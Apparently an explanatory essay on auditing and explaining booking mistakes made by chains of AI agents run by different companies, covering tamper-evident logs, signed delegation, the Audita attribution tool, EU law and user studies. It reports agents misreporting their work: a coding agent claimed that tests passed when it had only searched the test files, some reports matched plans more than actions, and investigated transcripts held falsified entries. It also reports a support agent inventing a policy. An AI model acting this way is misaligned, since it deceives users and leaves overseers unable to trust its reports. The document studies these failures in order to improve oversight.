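Context can change the meaning of an action. If B had first found a refundable room and lost it because the payment timed out, its choice of a second hotel would look more like haste than bias. Gaps in the record are also ambiguous. If D's log shows no check of the terms, D may have skipped the check or made it without recording it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may resolve this, but they treat the problem as open.

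One scale for evidence integrity runs from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry is tied to the one before it by a *hash*, a short code computed from the earlier entry's contents, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow. At level 3, a digital signature also lets outsiders verify the entries.

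A signature shows who vouched for an entry and that it has not changed since, but not that the entry is true, so C could sign the word "flexible" even if it were wrong. A company that holds the only copy of its log could also rewrite the log and sign it again. This is easier to detect in a chain across several companies, because the sender and receiver can each keep a copy of every handoff. If A signs "refundable preferred" and B keeps the message, the company behind A cannot later claim that A wrote "must".

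### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the card issuer has a rule that D may pay only if the hotel's terms meet the customer's condition. To check afterwards whether D followed the rule, an auditor needs a record of the payment, the condition and the terms.

| Customer's condition in the record | Hotel's terms in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund required | Full refund until the day of arrival | Complied |
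| Refund required | Non-refundable | Violated |
| Refund required | Nothing | Undecidable |
| Refund preferred | Non-refundable | Complied |

Nian and colleagues prove a general version of the third row. Suppose a rule π needs a set of fields *F*. If some field in *F* is missing from every recorded step that could help decide π, the result is ⊥, meaning that the record shows neither compliance nor violation. They call this "not a deep result", but it has a practical consequence. If the designers of D's log left out a field for cancellation terms, the rule is undecidable for every booking D has paid for, however many other details the log contains.

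The last row is worse for Ana because the record supports a definite but misleading conclusion. Anyone checking D's log would find no fault with D, since A had already changed her condition. Vague entries also cause trouble. If the terms field contains the word "flexible", nothing is missing, but a mechanical check cannot determine whether the room is refundable. Nian and colleagues cover only rules that a machine can check from the record, and leave rules that depend on meaning for later work.

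### The evidence so far

Nian and colleagues support their case with three tools of their own. One scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, of which it classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. They argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is reasonable, but the scan did not assess the records themselves, and a project's security findings do not show how complete its log is. One of the six projects, Generative Agents, is a 2023 simulation of human behaviour, so its weaknesses are little evidence of how a travel company's agent keeps records.

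The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes signed, hash-linked records. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Few users would notice this delay, because a language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The card issuer could therefore hardly argue that checking and recording each payment would make D too slow. But Aegis records the agent that makes a call much more reliably than the chain of requests behind it. If it were installed at D, its records would show that D paid €420 but not that the request began with Ana.

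The third tool is for cases where logs are missing. It slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored 21.5% to 24.5%, while competing methods scored at most 4.2%. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the score is a simple share of correct answers, the tool did no better than guessing.

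The tool would not help Ana anyway, because it needs a fair amount of text to detect a statistical pattern, and a single word misled B. All four companies would also have to install it in advance and give an auditor their keys. If they were willing to do that, they could keep logs instead.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully audit any one system or examine any commercial deployments. Their results show that parts of an auditable system take few resources to build, but nobody has yet shown that these parts together produce a reliable verdict.

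### What changes when several companies hold the records

Inside one company, an auditor can ask a single manager for the logs. Qian and colleagues say that in a multi-principal system, each principal should be able to verify independently what happened, who decided it and what they knew at the time. Ana's four companies would struggle to meet this requirement even if all of them kept good logs.

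The logs may share no identifier that links them. A might file the booking as trip 7731, B as a search session, C as quote 22 and D as a card transaction. An auditor could try to match these records by date and amount, but a busy hotel may have several three-night bookings at €140. The logs may also omit the handoffs. If A logs "contacted booking agent" and B logs only the search it ran, neither log shows where "must" became "preferred".

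The companies' clocks can also disagree, which makes it hard to tell what an agent knew when it acted. Qian and colleagues' protocol, MPAC, uses a shared counter instead of clock times. Important messages must also carry a marker showing which earlier events the sender had taken into account. With this marker, an auditor could tell whether B had seen C's offer before ranking the hotels. But MPAC needs a coordinator to put the messages in order, so the companies would have to agree on who runs it.

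Trade secrets are a further obstacle, since companies have good reasons to connect their agents without revealing how they work. The travel company will not publish its ranking rule, but it might let an independent auditor read the rule in confidence and report only whether commission changed the order of the hotels. Nian and colleagues list a more general version of this as an open problem, in which several parties each hold part of the record and need to reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole.

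Some influences on an agent never appear in the messages between agents. The hotel and the travel company may have agreed on the commission a year before Ana made her request, in which case even a perfect record of the handoffs would not show it. An auditor would find it only in B's instructions or in the contract between the two companies.

### An investigation with one company's help

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) gives an idea of the access an outsider needs when one company holds the records. It examined an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

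They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. The company gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. It also gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved.

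The investigators had to reconstruct much of the record. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated when each action happened. They pieced together about 6,000 files from fragments and traced messages back to the agents that had written them. From a random sample of 100 messages, they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

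Their access also depended on what OpenAI chose to supply. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. They received a much larger set only for the third visit, based on a simple search for any contact with the message board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the report states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted.

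The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysing agents had misled them.

The record of Ana's booking would be far easier to read, since it might fit on a few pages, but it would be harder to get. OpenAI had invited the investigators in and twice asked them back. Ana would need similar help from four companies, at least some of which would expect to lose money by helping.

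### Identifiers and activity logs

Making the separate logs match is a modest first step. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers measures such as agent identifiers and activity logs for this kind of oversight. An *agent identifier* shows others which agent they are dealing with and can include the company behind it. An *activity log* records what the agent received and did.

A could generate a random number for Ana's booking and attach it to the first handoff. Each agent would copy the number into its messages and log entries, together with its identifier and the exact text it had received and sent. An auditor could then collect everything with that number and compare the two copies of each handoff. If A's log had "must" and B's had "preferred", somebody had changed the message or one of the logs. If both logs had "preferred", A had written that word.

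Using identifiers needs no shared database and reveals no trade secrets. But an identifier without a signature proves little, since a dishonest agent can copy another agent's. The travel company could also admit that agent B received the message but deny that agent A had authority to make a booking.

### Signed delegation

*Signed delegation* deals with authority. South and colleagues (2025) propose giving agents signed tokens that state in machine-readable form what they may do, according to Nian and colleagues. A stricter version also prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it has. In Ana's case, it could work as follows:

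1. Ana's phone signs a permission for A: one room for three nights, at most €450, refund required, valid until midnight.
2. A signs a permission for B, which may add limits but not remove any. A could lower the price limit to €430, for example.
3. B asks D to pay and attaches both permissions.
4. D verifies the signatures, confirms that B's permission lies within A's, and compares the hotel's terms with both.

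The rule is that B may make only bookings that A may make, or *P*(B) ⊆ *P*(A), where *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the sets of bookings each may make. "Refundable preferred" breaks this rule because it would let B book non-refundable rooms, which A may not book. D could detect this without knowing why A changed the word.

The method still depends on accurate information about the room. If C falsely marked the room as refundable, D would pay, but Ana would at least have a signed false statement, which is much better evidence against the hotel than the word "flexible".

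Proving that an agent had permission is different from proving that it caused the result. Suppose B had found ten refundable rooms within the price limit and chosen the most expensive because of the commission. Every signature would be valid, but Ana would still have paid too much. Now suppose A's permission had expired a minute before D paid. The payment would be unauthorised, but that would not explain why the room was non-refundable. Nian and colleagues consider tracing causes across several agents a largely unsolved problem, even where signed tokens establish who was allowed to act.

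### Audita

Audita, which Du and Chen published in August 2026, is meant to supply both kinds of proof. Every message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it responds to, and a statement of the effect its author intends. A recorder regularly computes one hash for each batch of messages and publishes it, so anyone can detect later changes.

After a bad outcome, Audita follows the citations backwards. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and uses the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to assign each of the others a degree of responsibility. It then reruns the events without each supposed cause to test whether the risk of the outcome falls. Finally, it checks whether each agent broke a duty registered in advance. An agent is *culpable* only if it helped cause the outcome and broke such a duty.

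This last step could change the verdict on Ana's booking. In the main account of the four faults, D has a degree of 1 and A has a degree of 1/2. If the registered duties include "pass on the customer's conditions unchanged" but nothing about checking terms, A is culpable and D is only involved. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the causal facts the same, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. The companies that write the list of duties would therefore have a lot of influence over who gets blamed.

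Du and Chen compared Audita with language models acting as judges.

| Test | Audita | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Error on real failures by agents solving school mathematics problems | 0.159 | 0.589 |
| Average error on five kinds of simulated accident | 0.000 | 0.303 to 0.343 |
| Blamed somebody for an accident with no culprit | 0% | 100% |
| Right agent, Who&When | 40.8% | 41.3% to 51.1% |
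| Right step, Who&When | 32.1% | 25.5% to 33.7% |

The error is the total difference between the degrees of responsibility a method reports and the correct ones, where "correct" means correct under Audita's definitions, including its duties. The judges name a single culprit, so they cannot get a perfect score when two agents share responsibility. Audita's zero error on simulated accidents is a useful check that it calculates what it is supposed to, but it does not show that a court or an injured customer would accept the answer.

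The Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides credit or blame by averaging over possible combinations of participants, is a fairer comparison for Audita. It scored 0.223 on the mathematics failures, much closer to Audita's 0.159, and was more accurate than Audita with the smallest model tested. On Who&When, where nobody can rerun the recorded events, a reduced version of Audita had no clear advantage over the judges.

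Audita's resistance to tampering is more impressive. When Du and Chen forged messages in an unsigned record, an innocent agent was blamed in all 450 trials, but forgeries in the signed record changed nothing. Deleting messages made Audita's answers less precise, but the range it gave always included the true degree. Dishonest agents with valid keys could still arrange for an innocent agent to actually help cause the harm, and did so in all 600 trials. Audita never found that agent culpable, because the agent had broken no duty.

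These guarantees rest on three assumptions, which are harder to meet when several companies are involved.

| Assumption | In Ana's chain |
|---|---|
| Investigators can rerun the agents exactly | Mostly fails, because four companies control the agents and may since have updated their models |
| Agents influence one another only through recorded messages | Fails, because the commission never appeared in a message |
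| Nobody steals a signing key | Could hold, if every company protects its keys |

If exact reruns are impossible, Audita can rerun the events many times and estimate each cause's effect statistically. This still requires the companies to cooperate and keep the old versions of their agents. Du and Chen also tested what happens when some influence bypasses the record. When they moved 31% of the coordination outside it, 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible, but Audita did not wrongly blame anyone in 1,200 trials. In Ana's case, it could therefore miss the hotel's payments to the travel company without shifting the blame for them to A.

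Du and Chen tested the full version of Audita only in simulations and on agents they ran themselves. Ana's companies would also have to agree on a message format, a recorder and a list of duties before anything went wrong. A marketplace could require this of its members, but on the open internet, a hotel that expects to lose disputes could decline.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

European law will require some AI systems to keep logs, but the requirement does not yet apply and probably won't cover hotel bookings. High-risk AI systems will have to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and the same minimum applies to deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on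 data protection, can change that period.

Du and Chen describe the Act's record-keeping obligation as already in force. The Act is in force, but as of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices

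High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Hotel booking is not among the Annex III areas that the law firm Arthur Cox lists. Even if it were, each company would have to keep only the logs under its own control, and Article 12 does not require a shared booking number or protection against tampering. Six months may also be too short. If Ana booked in January for a stay in August, the companies could delete their logs before she tried to cancel.

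Data-protection law may help her more. In the EU, she can ask each company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which should include her instruction to A. The copy probably would not include B's ranking rule, because the rule is not about her and is a trade secret.

### What a full record reveals about the user

A complete record of Ana's booking would contain a lot she might not want to share. Besides her father's illness and her budget, it could reveal which hotels she rejected and where she will sleep on three nights. A year of these records would reveal far more, and each company that kept a copy would be another place someone could steal them from.

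Nian and colleagues accept that keeping thorough records can conflict with *data minimisation*, the legal principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but do not show which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

Hashes can help with part of the problem. A could combine Ana's message with a long random number, hash the result, and put only the hash in the shared record. In a dispute, Ana would give the message and the random number to an arbitrator, who would recompute the hash and check whether it matched. If A hashed the message alone, a curious company could hash likely messages, such as "refund required", until one matched. A could later delete the message and leave the hash, which by itself reveals almost nothing. But a hash doesn't help D before it pays, because D needs to read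 the condition to check it.

Identifiers carry a similar risk. If A used the same number for all of Ana's purchases, companies could combine their records and build a profile of her. A new random number for each booking would still link the four logs, but companies couldn't use it to connect one booking to another.

The amount of personal data an audit needs also depends on its purpose. To decide whether D should have paid, an auditor needs Ana's condition, the hotel's terms and the payment, none of which includes information about her father or the hotels she rejected. To find out whether commission influenced B, the auditor would also need her search and the full list of results. The travel company could keep those and give an outside body only their hash, so an auditor could later check that nobody had changed them since.

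## Explaining what happened to a non-specialist

Ana asked for a room she could cancel, and she wants to know why she got one she can't. Even if all four companies kept complete records and let her read them, she might not find the answer among the search queries, room codes and signatures.

People often want to know why one thing happened instead of another they expected. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, calls such questions *contrastive* and shows that their answers can be much shorter. The paper deals with an older kind of agent, which chooses its actions based on explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. In its main example, an agent needs a staff card to fetch coffee from an office kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including the fact that a colleague who keeps coffee in her office was out. The answer to "why did you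 get your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two: the agent's own card was available, and the agent preferred it.

The same applies to Ana's question. The hotel had a room on the right nights and her card was valid, but both would also have been true of a refundable booking, so the explanation can leave them out and cover only the four faults. However, a language model has no explicit list of reasons to filter, so somebody has to work out the relevant differences from the records.

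Winikoff also tested such explanations on 104 people recruited online, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Contrastive explanations earned more trust than full ones (a median of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot), but participants preferred them in only two of six scenarios and the full version in two others. One contrastive explanation gave the robot's reason for using a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. It answered a question that people who hadn't expected a toss would not have asked. Ana may similarly want to know why nobody asked her before paying, which needs a different answer.

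Fuller explanations did not always help. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. The study measured trust and opinions but did not test whether participants could answer questions about what the system had done.

### Faithful, complete and comprehensible

An explanation is *faithful* if its statements are true and the causes it names contributed to the result. It is *complete* if it leaves out nothing that would change the answer to the user's question, and *comprehensible* if the person it is meant for can follow and use it.

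| What Ana receives | Faithful | Complete | Comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents' logs and instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I booked the room that best met your requirements" | No | No | Yes |
| "The hotel's agent called the rate flexible" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Offer 22 had the highest ranking score" | Yes | No | No |

The statement about the hotel's agent is true, but Ana would probably conclude that only the hotel was at fault. Adding the other three faults would correct that impression but make the account harder to follow.

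Simplifying an explanation can also make it inaccurate. "You got this room because I passed on your request wrongly" is easy to understand, but it makes A's mistake sound decisive, and it wasn't if C's wording alone was enough to mislead B. An accurate sentence would have to cover all four faults, and most people would need to read it twice to understand it.

### What agents report about their own work

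Most users never see a log of an agent's actions, only a *self-report*, the account the agent writes of its own work for whoever gave it the task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much these reports cover, using 5,851 sessions between software developers and coding agents. The study compared the agent's final message in each session with the actions that software had logged, about 356,000 across all sessions.

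On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. The researchers also gave each report to a language model, rather than to human readers, and asked it to list the kinds of action behind the report, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. When compared with the log, these lists scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model could recover roughly a fifth of the record.

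The 9.4% figure makes the reports look worse than they are. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. By this measure, "I checked the cancellation terms of 40 hotels" would count as covering one check and omitting 39, even though it would tell Ana all she needed to know about them.

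More worryingly, the reports were only slightly less complete when the work had problems. The share of omitted actions was about 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. Ana therefore could not tell from a report's length whether the work had problems.

Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. These were claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the share of all claims that the log supports may be much higher.

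When an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it did. If A planned to find a refundable room, compare prices and book, its report might describe those steps even though the room it booked was non-refundable. The correlation was fairly strong (0.55), but the comparison used only broad kinds of action. A log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly, so part of the correlation may come from the measure.

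### What people do with a trace

Users who distrust an agent's account of its own work could instead read the trace, the record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent carried out tasks in a web browser and displayed its steps with screenshots.

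In the opening study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. This happened to six participants, and only three of them noticed.

The researchers then tested different summaries of finished runs. Participants correctly judged whether the agent's answer was right 57% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 77% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But several people who accepted wrong answers wrote that the process had looked reasonable. A flowchart of Ana's booking would look reasonable too, since the agents searched, chose a hotel and paid.

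For the last study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace and linked each item to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
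| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in wrongly accepted answers (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts, calculated from the published averages, are less encouraging than the percentages. People accepted as many wrong answers with the new display as with the old one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. Participants caught errors faster, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The size of that increase in confidence is very uncertain because there were only 11 such answers per display.

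One likely reason is that the new display relied on the agent's own account. If the trace incorrectly recorded a requirement as met, the display gave it a green tick. In Ana's case, a display built from A's records might show a tick beside "refundable if possible", giving her less reason to look up the terms.

Involving people while the agent works might help more than a better display afterwards. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent that pauses after each important step, explains it and lets the user change it. They compared it with an ordinary agent in a study with 16 people, mostly graduate students. When participants explained what the agent had done, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points after using the step-by-step version and 2.94 after using the ordinary one. But they completed about the same share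 of the task, 53% against 50%, and they may have been repeating explanations they had just read. Pausing at every step would also take away much of the reason for asking A to book the room.

All these studies concern single systems and mostly skilled users. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about an agent's work 38% faster with a new interface, but the work was technical research. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) used tasks that needed several agents, but its 13 participants rated their familiarity with language models at 5.9 out of 7. *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026) was larger, with 100 participants, and compared one agent with several, but it measured people's experience of film recommendations. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) was also larger, with 131 participants recruited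 online, but they used explanations from one planning system.

No published study seems to have tested what non-specialists understand from the records of several agents working for different companies. Ana would probably do worse than the technology employees, who accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even though they knew their task was to check them.

### Different readers and different purposes

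An engineer repairing A needs different information than Ana does. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, and found three broad purposes for transparency. Developers want to see what information each agent had at each moment to find faults. Users need to know what the system can and cannot do and whether to trust it. Auditors need to trace how the system used data and reached its results. One display can hardly serve all three, since the detail that helps a developer may overwhelm a user.

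The "catch-22" is that customers need transparency before they can rely on a system for long, but they first want proof that the system works. Companies therefore have little reason to build in transparency early. Another participant said that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them". For Ana, it becomes relevant when she tries to cancel, and by then the companies may have deleted the records.

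The interviewees were builders describing what they thought users needed, and builders may picture these systems differently from how a user should. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft developers thought of the agents as teams, with roles such as assistant and reviewer. That picture suits one company's system, but it could mislead Ana into thinking that B and C were on her side.

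Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure. Of the 242 incidents in which the agent had led the task, 91 involved an agent that went beyond what the user had understood they were delegating, 40 involved information whose origin was unclear, and 38 involved an error that nobody noticed in time. Only 19 involved a user who could not see what the agent was doing. These numbers reflect what the press reports, so they do not measure how common each failure is.

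Still, they suggest that letting users see more of what happens would not solve everything. Customers of the coding tool Cursor once received a message from "Sam" that explained a login fault as company policy. Sam was an AI agent, and the policy did not exist. The customers could read the whole message but did not know where it came from. Ana would be in the same position if A passed on "flexible rate" without mentioning that the hotel's sales agent had supplied the phrase. Salerno and colleagues similarly found that software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see and review, and are less sure about decisions and data use behind the scenes.

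### What EU law entitles users to know

As of December 2026, EU law gives Ana several rights to information, but no right to an explanation of the whole chain. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Ana already knows A is an AI. She never deals directly with B, C or D, so the rule does not require anyone to tell her about them.

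Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on certain high-risk systems, so it does not apply to a hotel booking.

The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court required a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and held that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal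 trade secrets, a court or data-protection authority must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), extended these rules to the previous step in a chain. A credit agency's score can itself count as the decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. Ana could argue that B's ranking was such a decision, but she would probably fail because a poor choice of hotel is less serious than a refusal of credit.

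Consumer law comes closest to covering Ana's problem. It forbids companies from showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing payments for a higher position, and an increased commission can count as such a payment. If Ana had searched on the travel company's website herself, the company might well have had to tell her about any such payment. It is less clear whether a search by A counts as a consumer's search, or whether telling A would be enough.

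Each of these rights applies to one company's system, decision or search results. To learn how four companies' agents produced one booking, Ana would have to ask each company and combine the answers herself.

### Two accounts of the same booking

A's self-report might look like this:

> Your hotel is booked! I compared the available options and chose the best match for your preferences, a three-night stay at a flexible rate for €420 in total. The payment has gone through.

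This is easy to read, but Ana would believe that she could get her money back. A's provider could defend most of it, because B did compare hotels, C did call the rate flexible, D did pay, and "preferences" matches what A told B.

A more useful explanation would begin with the difference between what she asked for and what she got:

> The room I booked is non-refundable, although you told me it had to be refundable. If you cancel, you could lose the full €420. I told the travel company's agent that you preferred a refundable room, when I should have said that you required one. It ranked this hotel above one with a refundable room at the same price because this hotel pays more commission. The hotel's agent called the rate "flexible", and your card issuer's agent paid without checking the terms. I suggest contacting the travel company first, because it handled the booking. I have attached your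 original request and the hotel's offer. I don't know whether you will get a refund.

This version is longer, but Ana can act on it without knowing what a language model or a handoff is. It leaves out that correcting A's wording alone might not have saved the booking. An engineer would want to know that, but it doesn't change where Ana should complain.

Writing it would take evidence from all four companies.

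| Statement | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana required a refundable room | Her original message | Ana and A's provider |
| The room is non-refundable | The cancellation terms for this booking | The hotel |
| A wrote "preferred" | The message from A to B | A's provider and the travel company |
| Commission put this hotel first | B's ranking rule, and a rerun without commission | The travel company |
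| C called the rate "flexible" | The message from C to B | The hotel and the travel company |
| D did not check the terms | A log that records whether a check took place | The card issuer |

The statement about commission is the hardest to support. B's instructions could show that commission counted in the ranking, but only a rerun or an equivalent calculation could show that it changed the order.

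A could write the most important part of the explanation with very little help. It has Ana's request and its own message to B, and it could look up the booking terms or ask for them. It could tell Ana that the room is non-refundable, that it weakened her condition in its message to B, and that it doesn't know why B chose this hotel. This explanation would be incomplete, but it would let her complain while there was still time.

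The explanation leaves out why A wrote "preferred". A could quote its message from the log, but if Ana asked for its reasons, the model would generate new text that might have little to do with how it produced the word. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research showing that models' stated reasoning can differ from the process behind their answers.

### An AI that explains the chain

A company is unlikely to pay a person to investigate a €420 booking, so one proposal is to give the records to an AI and have it explain them to the user. An AI can read thousands of log entries, translate technical terms and answer follow-up questions. Ana could ask why the room was non-refundable, then why nobody had asked her.

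Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) built something similar for data analysis, called *MUSE*. It reads another agent's log while the agent works, describes the work at five levels of detail and flags suspicious steps. They tested it with 15 people, nine of whom had neither long training in computer science nor experience building agents. The five who used MUSE found the work easier to follow than did the groups with raw logs or simpler summaries, and trusted the results more. They also resolved an average of 2.8 warnings, compared with 0.8 in the group whose summaries included warnings but no help in fixing them.

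However, participants most often acted on warnings that had an obvious fix and tended to leave unaddressed those that required a judgement about what the data meant. A warning that "flexible" might not mean "refundable" would require such a judgement. Chen and colleagues also found no evidence that participants could tell whether a stronger or a weaker model was doing the analysis, much as in Project Deal. Groups of five are too small to settle either point.

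An explainer also has to serve the user's interests. If A explains its own work, its provider has a reason to prefer a reassuring summary. An explainer supplied by the travel company could describe every message accurately but omit the commission. If Ana or a consumer organisation paid for the explainer, its designers would have better incentives, but they would still need to test it, because Li and Shi's experiments showed that models do not always keep acting in their principal's interests when another party pressures them.

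Even a loyal explainer depends on its sources. If it has only A's self-report, it can do little more than rephrase that report. With every log, it could still repeat C's "flexible" as a fact. It may also accept other agents' claims too easily. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked the 99 claims by hand and also had a language model judge them. The model found support for 66, and the human check found support for 36. That model was a small one from 2025, and newer ones may be stricter. But the much newer agents that helped Wijk and colleagues investigate OpenAI's incident also made errors that people overlooked for some time.

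Ana can check the statements that matter most to her without needing a second AI to check the explainer, a third to check the second, and so on. If the explainer puts her original message next to the hotel's cancellation terms, she can see the conflict herself, as long as the terms are genuine. She can't check the claim about commission this way, so the explainer should tell her who supplied it and whether anyone has verified it. A green tick should mean that the explainer has found independent evidence, such as the hotel's published terms, not just that an agent reported success.

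If the companies won't let Ana's explainer read their logs, it could still ask them specific questions, such as whether this hotel would have ranked first without a commission, and request signed answers.

Researchers could test such an explainer by giving non-specialists a set of bookings, some of them with a mistake like Ana's. One group would get the agent's self-report, another the records and a third the explainer. The researchers would count how many bad bookings each group accepted and ask how sure people were. Ratings of clarity and trust would not be enough, because the reassuring summary could do well on both.
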